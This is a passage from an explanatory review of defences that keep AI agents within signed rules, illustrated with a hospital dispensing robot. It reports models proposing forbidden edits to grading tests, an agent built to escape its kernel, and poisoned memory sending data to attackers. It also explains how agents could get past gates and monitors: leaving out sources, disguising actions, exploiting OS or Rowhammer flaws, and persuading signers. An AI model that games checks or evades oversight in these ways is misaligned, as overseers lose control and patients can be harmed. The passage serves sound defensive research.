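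Another test used six banking tasks and a model set up to trust whatever its tools returned. The attacker's transfer went through in all six tasks with no defence or with signatures alone, and in none with the full system. But when the gate refused the transfer, the agent completed only two of the six tasks the user wanted. It completed four when the gate replaced the attacker's account number and amount with those on a trusted bill. Ouyang and Hou took that trusted information from the benchmark's answers, whereas a hospital would need a real source for it.

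### Sources that go missing

The protection depends on the accuracy of the list of sources and their weights. The simplest method, used in the scripted test, gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent has just retrieved. This catches every source on the list, but it also marks a note as untrusted when the outside source had no real influence on it. A second language model can estimate the influence more finely, though its estimates may fall as the agent summarises its own summaries. Ouyang and Hou simulated a chain of five links with weights of 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the threshold *τ* at 0.3, the last weight is too low to count, so the system treats the final note as trusted.

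An attacker can also lower a planted source's weight by mixing it with harmless ones. With the same threshold, the attack failed at a weight of 0.5 and succeeded at 0.2.

A motivated agent can more easily leave the source out. By default, a note with no listed source counts as trusted, and the attack succeeded when the agent omitted the source. The software tries to prevent this by filling in the sources from the agent's most recent retrieval, but an agent could presumably get around that by looking up something harmless just before it writes the note.

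This weakness matters more for the dispensing robot than for the systems Ouyang and Hou had in mind. Their attacker is an outsider who plants text for the agent to find, and they assume the model's weights are trustworthy. A backdoored model could write harmful notes and list only reputable sources. Ouyang and Hou suggest attesting the model separately, which would reveal whether it was replaced after the supervisor signed, but not whether it already had a backdoor.

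They also tested a strict setting that refuses any sensitive action based on a note without a source. It blocked the omission attack, but also a legitimate reminder that the user had given the agent directly.

### Approving one value at a time

Another approach is to hide untrusted text from the model that makes the decisions. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) labels each block of memory by source: typed by the user, confirmed by the user, written by the agent, or untrusted. All tool output and any text the user pastes in start as untrusted. The deciding model receives only a numbered placeholder for each untrusted block. A separate model with no tools reads the text and finds the relevant parts.

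Suppose a supplier emails the hospital about a new tablet. The robot's deciding model requests the tablet's strength, receives placeholder 3 and passes it to the tool that updates the product table. The gate shows the pharmacist the exact value behind the placeholder, "500 mg", and its source. If the pharmacist accepts it, the system saves a new, confirmed copy for use with that tool and leaves the untrusted original unchanged.

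Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement. *Action Integrity* means that the user typed or confirmed every value that reaches a sensitive tool, byte for byte, for that tool. *Reasoning Integrity* means that if two runs start with the same typed input and random choices, and the screens and gate decisions are also the same, the model behaves identically in both, however much the hidden text differs. An attacker can therefore influence the model only through something that appears on the screen. To prove the theorems, they check that no single operation the memory allows leaks untrusted text, which means that no sequence of operations can.

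The program Lean has checked the proofs for the single-user case, which all but rules out logical errors in them, but it has not checked that real software matches the model. The theorems also assume that the system labels sources correctly, that stored blocks never change and that the screen shows exactly what the tool will receive. Action Integrity further assumes that a person who accepts a value intends it.

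None of this makes the value true. Jiang and colleagues write, "Trust denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness." If the new tablet actually contains 1 g, the pharmacist has confirmed a false figure, and both theorems will still hold even though the gate counts every tablet at half its strength.

A confirmation also covers more than she might expect, because it applies to a value and a tool, whatever the task, the time or the other values in the call. If she confirms "1000 mg" for the dispensing tool because one patient needs that much paracetamol, the robot can later send "1000 mg" to the same tool for a different drug. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may combine values that nobody approved together. So the action gate must still check the complete order against the rules.

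PerMIT was tested on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker's email plants an instruction in an assistant's memory. When the user mentions a topic such as health or tax in a later session, the instruction tells the assistant to send private information to the attacker. Without a defence, the attack's success rate depended heavily on the model and the type of memory. It reached 80% for Kimi K2.5 but was always zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

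When PerMIT used a language model to decide at the gate, no attack succeeded on any of the models. But even a gate that accepted everything let through only 0 to 10% of attacks, and the hidden reader sometimes removed or refused an attack before it reached the gate. The results are therefore better evidence for keeping untrusted text away from the deciding model than for the gate model's judgement. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested attackers who keep adapting their text to get past PerMIT.

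These automatic gatekeepers also rejected 8% to 32% of harmless requests on the four main models. Kimi K2.5 scored 90 out of 100 on ordinary memory tasks when every gate decision was correct, and 50 when a small model made those decisions.

### A proof attached to each action

MemLineage and PerMIT establish where the values in an action came from. Gabbay's certificates of validity, proposed in June 2026, concern the action itself. Each is a short proof that an order satisfies a formal policy.

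A certificate identifies the policy and the proposed action. It also contains the public data needed for the check, the proof, the proof's verification key and a hash of the proof system's settings. In the arithmetic behind the proof, zero means true and "and" becomes addition. "Or" can be expressed as multiplication, because a product is zero if either factor is zero.

Take a policy that requires the new total to be at most 4000 mg *or* the patient to be exempt. Let *x* be 1 for an exempt patient and 0 for anyone else. For an order that raises the total from 3500 mg to 4500 mg, the policy becomes

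(4500 − 3500 − 1000)² + 1 × (*x* − 1)²

The 1 in front of the last bracket means that the total exceeds the limit. If *x* is 0, the result is 1 and the robot can't make a valid certificate. If *x* is 1, the result is 0 and it can. An agent that can write to the exemption field can therefore get a valid proof for an overdose.

The proof also has to include the steps that lead to a result. Gabbay's system, for example, rejects the true claim that 2² = 4 if the proof omits the steps for 2¹ and 2⁰. A proof of a dose total would likewise need to include the running sum.

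Some of the data can stay secret, so a hospital could prove to an outside auditor that each order was within the limit without revealing the patient's earlier doses. But the proof only shows that *some* data satisfy the equation. If nothing ties the hidden doses to the ward's records, the robot can claim that the patient has had none. The public part of the certificate should therefore include a signed hash of the dose table, and the policy should require the hidden doses to match it. The proof is then as reliable as the table, so it carries over any errors there, such as a dose falsely marked as cancelled.

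Even with true data, a valid certificate doesn't show that the policy is right. Gabbay calls this the specification gap and thinks that mathematics and cryptography can't close it alone. The certificate also doesn't replace the supervisor's signature, because the gate needs an authentic record of which policy and which verification key to accept. Without that record, the robot could prove that its order complies with an easier policy. The method is still a proposal, and Gabbay hasn't yet measured how much computation a typical proof would take.

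### What it costs to sign more

The supervisor could close many of these gaps by signing everything, including the definitions, weights, notes and facts. The robot would then know only what it knew at the last signing. The pharmacist already couldn't keep up with 400 proposed rule changes a day, and she would have to review the robot's notes and records too. Her signature would often add little, since she can't tell from her office whether a patient swallowed a tablet.

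An experiment by Jiang and colleagues gives some idea of what an agent loses when its knowledge needs approval. They had communities of 90 AI agents solve telephone-support problems and write down what they learned. Other agents then reviewed the entries, and an entry normally needed ten endorsements to become available to everyone without further checks. New agents tried 24 unfamiliar tasks twice each, with either no shared knowledge, all of it, or only the endorsed entries. A score of 1 means the agent completed every task.

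| Model | No shared knowledge | All entries | Endorsed entries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| GLM-5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the review cut the entries from 71 to 48, and the new agents kept about two thirds of the improvement. With Kimi K2.5, 64 of 66 entries passed, and the new agents kept about 90% of the improvement. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether chance could explain these differences, and the entries in this comparison contained no attacks for the review to remove. In a separate test, the researchers submitted 12 planted instructions, and none collected enough endorsements. The agents reviewed one another without human help, so the experiment measures lost knowledge but not a supervisor's time.

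The hospital can reduce the approval work by deciding what to sign based on what each piece of knowledge can affect. The robot's notes on which drawer sticks, or when the ward is busiest, need no approval as long as the gate never uses them. Some complete designs leave all learning outside the signed part for this reason. But that limits what the robot can do with a useful discovery. Suppose it notices that patients who take a certain pair of drugs often fall. It can warn a nurse at once, but the gate will keep dispensing the pair until the pharmacist has read the evidence and signed a new rule.

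## Complete designs and what their proofs assume

Some researchers have combined these parts into complete designs and published proofs that an AI system cannot defeat them. Wang and colleagues make the boldest claim, that their design, Governable AI, holds against an AI with "infinite intelligence" that is trying to cause a catastrophe.

In the main example, the AI drives a car and sends every steering or braking command to a separate controller. There, a *rule enforcement module* compares the command with the signed rules. The module combines the dispensing robot's checker and action gate, but it can correct a command as well as refuse it. If the AI requests a steering angle that is too sharp for the car's speed, the module substitutes the largest safe angle.

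Traffic officials write the rules in near-natural language, and an interpreter inside the module translates them into a formal language. Wang and colleagues say that excluding recursion and probabilities from the formal language makes the decision logic simple enough to test exhaustively or verify mathematically. The interpreter looks harder to verify because it has to capture what the officials meant.

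The design has two offline signing terminals, one for the rules and one for the module's code. This lets officials and programmers work separately, but whoever holds the code key can override the officials by signing a module that ignores their rules. Wang and colleagues suggest M-of-N approval for the rules, and the code needs it at least as much.

### Nine ways it could fail

Wang and colleagues list nine possible failures and reply to each. In the table, "platform" means the Trusted Platform Module and the software that works with it.

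| Possible failure | Reply from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The module has a bug | Its code is simple enough to verify, and mature rule engines already exist |
| The rules are inadequate | They assume adequate rules, since writing them isn't a technical problem |
| The AI reaches the brakes without using the module | The operating system blocks it |
| The AI alters the module | The platform verifies the module's signature before loading it |
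| The AI takes over the operating system | The platform protects the operating system from the moment it starts |
| The AI takes over the platform | The platform can protect itself against anything except physical attack |
| The AI alters the signing program | A platform on the offline terminal protects it |
| The AI alters the rules | The module verifies their signature |
| The signing key leaks | The key never leaves its chip |

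Most of these replies depend on another row of the table. The signature protects the rules only if the module, the signing program and the key are safe. The module is safe only if the platform is, and the brakes also need a safe operating system. Nearly everything ultimately depends on the platform and the key chip.

The reply about the operating system is the weakest. A platform of this kind can ensure that the car starts the genuine operating system, but an attacker may still exploit a flaw in that system once it is running. Wang and colleagues cite two established products as evidence, Windows BitLocker and Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture. BitLocker can tie a disk's encryption key to an unaltered start-up, and the Linux feature checks files when programs open them. Neither would detect a change made only in memory. The prototype runs on Linux, and the restriction that keeps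 other programs away from the brakes is part of the running Linux core, so an attacker who took over that core could remove the restriction.

Wang and colleagues put the AI on a separate device, which makes such an attack harder because the AI has to find a flaw in how the controller handles commands. They exclude physical attacks but include software attacks on hardware, such as Rowhammer, which could still threaten the controller if the AI managed to run a program there. None of the nine replies addresses Rowhammer.

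### What the formal proof proves

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical proof. Let *fix*(*c*, *q*, *s*) be the command that the genuine module sends to the car when the AI issues command *c*, the rules are *q* and the car is in state *s*. The argument then goes:

1. There are adequate rules *q*, which means that *fix*(*c*, *q*, *s*) is acceptable for every command *c* in every state *s*.
2. The signature check on the module shows that the running module is the genuine one.
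3. The signature check on the rules shows that the loaded rules are *q*.
4. Whatever command the AI issues, the car therefore receives an acceptable one.

The first step already contains most of the conclusion. The second and third steps come from cryptography, and for them the proof assumes that no two files have the same hash. Files that share a hash must exist, because there are only 2²⁵⁶ SHA-256 hashes and no limit to the number of files. Wang and colleagues reply that a collision is too unlikely to happen in the lifetime of the Earth. This is fair if the hash function is sound, but it makes the result extremely probable rather than certain.

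Other simplifications matter more in practice. The proof assumes a signature on the genuine module, so it doesn't cover a programmer signing a faulty one. It also assumes a signature on the adequate rules *q*, so it doesn't cover a rollback to last year's rules. The software as described does include a version check on updates, but the proof does not model versions. The proof also does not model time. It treats the module that passed the check as the module that is running, so it assumes that nothing changes in memory after loading.

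Wang and colleagues treat silence from the AI as a command to do nothing, and adequate rules must make that command acceptable too. If the AI stops sending commands at 100 km/h, the rules must still stop the car safely. If the brakes have failed on a steep hill, there may be no acceptable command. The dispensing robot is an easier case because doing nothing is usually harmless, though not when a patient needs an antidote.

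### Infinite intelligence

Wang and colleagues use "infinite intelligence" to mean that the AI knows the full design and source code, can find every flaw and can calculate the best attack. The AI doesn't know the signing keys, and its computing power must be limited, because with unlimited computing power it could forge signatures by trial and error.

If the AI can find every flaw, a single usable flaw in the trusted base would defeat the design, so the controller's software must have none. The proof does not establish whether Linux meets that standard.

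Wang and colleagues assume that people can write rules for all *foreseeable* risks. They add that the rules need to cover only current and near-future dangers, because officials can keep updating them. That plan is reasonable for ordinary accidents, but an AI with unlimited skill would look for a harmful action that nobody had foreseen, and would need to find only one before the next update.

The list of nine failures also omits persuading an official to sign a bad rule, although Wang and colleagues include deception among the AI's abilities. They can cover this case by assuming that the rules are adequate. But the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI models out-persuaded trained debaters, suggest that this is a strong assumption.

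Their own experiments tested a much weaker opponent, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was not trying to defeat the module. It had to plan a route across random maps while avoiding forbidden squares, with ten maps of each size and ten attempts on each map. Without the module, the model succeeded 90% of the time on 3 × 3 maps, 70% on 5 × 5 maps and 10% on 7 × 7 maps. With it, the model always succeeded. The module explained each forbidden move and let the model try again, so the experiment shows that clear rules and repeated chances help a poor planner.

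In other tests, an altered module failed to start, Linux blocked access to an altered rule file, and an unauthorised program couldn't open the port that controls the machinery. These results show that the protections work against direct tampering, but the tests didn't include attempts to exploit a flaw in Linux itself.

### A fixed boundary around a learning agent

A robot that keeps learning would fail a signature check on its weights after every training step. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by fixing what the agent may do while letting what it knows change freely. The supervisor writes a file that contains the agent's purpose, its prohibitions and the most authority it can ever have. The file's hash serves as the agent's identity, and anyone can recompute it when the agent starts. The agent's weights, memories, skills and tools stay outside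 the file, so the agent can keep learning without changing its hash.

The hash therefore identifies the limits on an agent but not the agent itself, and it would stay the same if someone replaced the robot's language model. Qin and colleagues tried to tell models apart by their behaviour, using 24 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as planning and when to refuse a task. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer to every question in all three rounds, so a hospital that relied on this test wouldn't notice if someone swapped one for the other.

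The gate in this design checks an action's effects, not the name the agent gives it. In the basic version, the supervisor lists the permitted effects, and the gate refuses any action with an unlisted effect. Suppose the robot may read patient records and email suppliers. A program that reads the records and emails them to a supplier has the further effect of sending patient data outside the hospital. If that effect isn't on the list, the gate refuses the program, even though it would allow each step separately.

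Qin and colleagues prove that an agent can combine permitted skills into new ones indefinitely without exceeding its authority. The proof assumes that the gate detects every effect, including those that arise only from the combination. Someone therefore has to think of "patient data leaves the hospital" as a separate effect before the robot tries it.

The agent can tighten the boundary by itself, but it needs the supervisor's signature to loosen it. A change counts as tightening only if it permits nothing that the old boundary forbade, so the agent can't trade one permission for another. The robot could lower its paracetamol limit from 4 g to 3 g, but it would then need a signature to restore the old limit. If it had lowered the limit on an antidote instead, a patient could die waiting for the signature.

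### The bound on widening

Qin and colleagues put an upper limit on the chance that the agent widens its own boundary:

P(widening) ≤ *F* + *C* + *I*

*F* is the *forgery advantage*, the chance that an attacker with a given amount of computing time wins the forgery game that Goldwasser and colleagues defined. *C* is the *collision advantage*, the chance that the attacker finds two different boundary files with the same hash and can substitute one for the other. *I* is the chance of an *implementation failure*, such as a bug that makes the checker accept an invalid signature.

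In the proof, the agent can widen the boundary only by forging the supervisor's signature, substituting another file with the same hash, or bypassing the software that enforces these checks. Its chance of success is therefore at most the sum of the chances of these three events.

With well-chosen algorithms, *F* and *C* are so small that *I* is nearly the whole sum. If there is a 2% chance that the agent finds and uses a flaw in the implementation, the bound is 2%, and longer keys won't reduce it. The theorem gives no way to calculate *I*, and it would still be true but guarantee nothing if *I* were 100%.

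A similar theorem covers the agent's actions. The chance that any action in a series exceeds the agent's authority is at most the chance that the gate misjudges at least one of them, plus the chances of an implementation failure and of a substitution that the hash fails to detect. The chance of a misjudgement can grow quickly with the number of actions. If the gate has an independent 0.01% chance of missing each forbidden action, an agent that tries 10,000 of them has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one past it.

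Neither bound depends on whether the agent has learned anything true. If the robot wrongly concludes that larger doses are safe at night, it will propose more overdoses, and the gate will compare them with the same 4 g limit. But a more skilled agent has a better chance of finding flaws in the gate and the software around it, so Qin and colleagues go too far when they say that the remaining problem no longer grows with the agent's competence.

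Both theorems also assume that the agent's learned components can't write to the boundary file, the store of supervisor signatures or the gate's code. Qin and colleagues call this "write-set discipline". They had to assume it because their mathematical model leaves out the memory chips, operating systems and administrators' passwords that determine whether a real robot can write to the file.

The theorems therefore assume that the agent can't overwrite its rules directly, and show that it can't get the same result indirectly by learning, combining skills or inventing its own principles. This is still useful, because a careless design could allow an indirect route, for example by letting a learned component add exceptions to the gate's list. But some trusted program also has to tighten the boundary when the agent requests it, and a mistake in telling tightening from loosening would add to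 *I*.

### Zero out of 32

In their main experiment, Qin and colleagues gave two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, faulty programs to repair and repeatedly told the models that the program was still failing its test. Without a gate, Mistral proposed forbidden changes to the test or another file used for grading in 27% of runs, and Qwen did so in 31%. Each model proposed such changes in all 12 runs on its hardest task. None of these attempts produced a passing result.

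With the gate, no forbidden change took effect. On one task, Qwen repaired the program honestly in all 12 runs with the gate, compared with 9 without it. On the hardest tasks, neither model managed an honest repair with or without the gate.

Qin and colleagues say the zero follows from the construction and is not an estimate. They are right, because the gate refuses whatever its monitor classifies as forbidden, but this means the zero doesn't measure how often the monitor fails to recognise a forbidden change. That rate is more informative. To measure it, the researchers disguised four kinds of forbidden action in eight ways each and tried the resulting 32 attempts on four monitors.

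| What the monitor examines | Share of attempts it allowed |
|---|---|
| The action's name and stated purpose | 0.75 |
| Forbidden text in the action | 0.50 |
| The action's likely effects, before it runs | 0.25 |
| Its effects before and while it runs | 0.00 |

Zero successful attacks in 32 attempts doesn't establish that the true success rate is zero. If the attempts were independent and randomly chosen, a monitor that misses 9% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 32 (0.91³²). But the researchers chose the disguises, and each monitor performed equally well on all four kinds of action, so the test provides closer to eight independent results than 32. With eight, even a monitor that misses 31% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping every attack.

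An agent that found a working disguise could also use it every time instead of choosing at random, so a single missed disguise would matter more than the average rate. Testing eight disguises can't show that all others would be caught.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor watches only part of what a program can do. They don't claim to have a reliable monitor for completely open-ended actions, since no program can correctly predict the effects of every other program. A gate can refuse anything it can't analyse, but then it will block some useful work. The dispensing robot's orders are much easier to analyse than a computer program because they contain only a patient, a drug and a dose.

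The researchers also tested whether an agent learns from refusals to respect its boundary. Each model wrote a general principle based on its past refusals and then used it on new tasks. Forbidden proposals fell from 34% to zero for Mistral, from 43% to 26% for Qwen and from 55% to 43% for a third small model, Phi-3.5-mini. With only seven new tasks for each model, none of these differences was statistically significant. The models did at least as well when the researchers mixed up the reasons for the refusals, which suggests that they had become more cautious in general without learning a specific rule. In a related test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made no forbidden choices even without such a principle. An agent trying to get past the gate could instead use its refusals as clues to what the gate detects.

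### Two company systems

Two companies have built systems of this kind. They described the systems and reported their own results in preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

*Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (Mazzocchetti, 2026) describes Aegis, which ties an agent to a sealed policy when the agent first starts. Each action needs a cryptographic proof that it complies with the policy, much like the certificates Gabbay proposed. If Aegis detects a change to the policy, it shuts the agent down, and no administrator can prevent this. Anyone who can damage the policy file can therefore stop the agent.

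In Mazzocchetti's tests, verification took a median of 238 milliseconds when someone had altered the policy's hash, and the proofs delayed each action by about 9.4 milliseconds. The governed agent stayed within its policy in 98.2% of episodes, compared with 65.7% for an agent without Aegis. Mazzocchetti also claims that actions violating the policy cannot execute, which would make the figure 100%, but doesn't explain the remaining 1.8%.

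Aegis also lets AI validators do the supervisor's job. Five validators consider changes to the policy, and any three can approve one. If all five run on similar models, an argument that deceives one may well deceive the others, but the paper claims safety only if at most one validator is faulty. Mazzocchetti, who founded the company that developed Aegis, has not released the system's full source code, though the paper acknowledges that independent replication would strengthen its claims.

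Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, describe a gate that their company, ARYA Labs, uses to control a system that improves its own software. They criticise several competing products for letting the agent, or software running alongside it, decide whether to call the check. Their gate, which they call a kernel, runs as a separate program on the only route to an action. The agent can't start unless it can reach the kernel.

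They tested the kernel on a copy of their production system, using an agent designed to escape. The agent proposed 1,000 changes to its own software, of which 704 targeted the protected core, including the policy and the kernel itself. The kernel refused all 704 and allowed the 296 harmless ones. When the operator activated a kill switch, the kernel refused another 300 changes, including harmless ones. In a separate series of 6,240 authorization requests, they recorded no bypass.

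The test assumed that the agent couldn't read the operator's signing key or alter the settings of the program that manages the policy. Dobrin and Chmiel designed the attacks themselves and have not yet commissioned an outside team to attack the kernel. They ran the escape test inside a larger system, so other researchers can't repeat it with the public code alone.

The machine-checked proof covers only a small part of the kernel's software. One part of the proof covers a simplified model of the gate, and the other covers the real code of one function, which decides whether to allow further requests after the kernel has stopped responding. This function has only 12 possible combinations of inputs. The code that verifies signatures and applies the policy has passed tests, but nobody has proved it correct.

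Dobrin and Chmiel also give an example of how much tests can miss. After they translated the kernel from Python into Rust, the two versions produced matching output for 1,000 test requests and rejected the same 17 kinds of attack. But nine differences appeared in the first full comparison on the live system.

### Proofs about models of machines

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to cover far more than this. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that a capable AI would look for ways around locked hardware. The two now argue that mathematical proof can stop even such an AI, because no amount of intelligence lets it do something provably impossible.

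The plan relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find. A program of about 300 lines can check any proof written for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics. An untrusted AI could therefore write a program and a proof that the program meets a human specification, and a small trusted checker, not written by the AI, would verify the proof. Drones, computers and DNA synthesis machines would contain secure hardware that prevents them from operating without a valid proof. Rules enforced in the same way would determine who may change a specification.

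Unlike a signature, which shows who approved a program, a proof of this kind shows what the program will do. If the hospital could specify exactly what it wanted from a new checker, the pharmacist would have to judge that specification but not the code itself.

Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that this is the only path to guaranteed control. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement with no proof must be false in some situation the axioms allow. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that a safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find out how. The reasoning works for a completely described machine, because in principle someone could check every state. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, and the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, so a machine can be safe even if nobody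 ever proves it. Tegmark and Omohundro would still object to relying on that machine, because its users would have no guarantee.

A more serious objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical model of a machine, and the real machine may behave differently. Suppose programmers prove that the gate never opens the drug drawer if the recorded total would exceed 4,000 mg. If their model of memory leaves out Rowhammer, an attacker can still use it to change the limit, and the drawer will open for an overdose even though the proof is correct.

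The problem gets worse as the claim gets broader. The claim that the gate sends no opening signal above 4,000 mg concerns a small digital device, which engineers can model well. Proving that paracetamol never harms a patient would require a model of the drawer, the nurse and the patient's liver. There is no complete set of formal rules for the biology, and the hospital couldn't measure a patient accurately enough to apply them anyway. Tegmark and Omohundro want biochemical design systems to reject anything that isn't provably safe for humans. A computer can prove that a DNA sequence isn't on a list of known dangers, but this is much weaker than proving that the sequence is safe.

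Tegmark and Omohundro accept that much of this work remains to be done. They call for ways to limit the error in treating a physical device as a computation, sensors with proven accuracy, and proofs that a device would detect every physically possible form of tampering. Such a device could erase its keys when it detected tampering, though they note that attackers might trigger this deliberately to disable it. The disagreement is mostly about whether researchers can close these gaps. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to make proofs much easier to find, and in 2022 an AI system had already proved 82.6% of MetaMath's theorems. But finding proofs faster doesn't make a model of the liver more accurate. That requires measurements and experiments.

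In a passage reproduced in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel warns that a safety proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Omissions from a proof's model of the system seem a more immediate danger. Rowhammer, for example, required no new physics, but the usual model of memory had left it out.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits. In ongoing work, Young proves that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves them quickly in every case. This matters less for a small gate, because engineers can choose a design that is easy to verify. Chip makers already use automatic provers on NP-complete problems.

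In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one approach among several but says that many papers "substantially over-claim". The papers by Wang and colleagues and by Dobrin and Chmiel fit that description, since the proofs in each cover much less than its main claim.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example of proving code correct. A neural network learned to add numbers, a program extracted the network's method as ordinary code, and a proof then showed that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. This works because addition, unlike "emergency" or "harm", has an exact definition.

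Tegmark also proposes a legal standard that doesn't necessarily require complete proof. He would ban artificial general intelligence that lacks at least "quantitative safety bounds", just as the law bans the sale of drugs without them. For the dispensing robot, such a bound would have to include the chance of an implementation failure, which is harder to estimate from tests than a drug's risks are. An agent that had found a flaw in its gate could behave perfectly throughout the tests and use the flaw afterwards, whereas a drug's side effects don't depend on whether anyone is watching for them.
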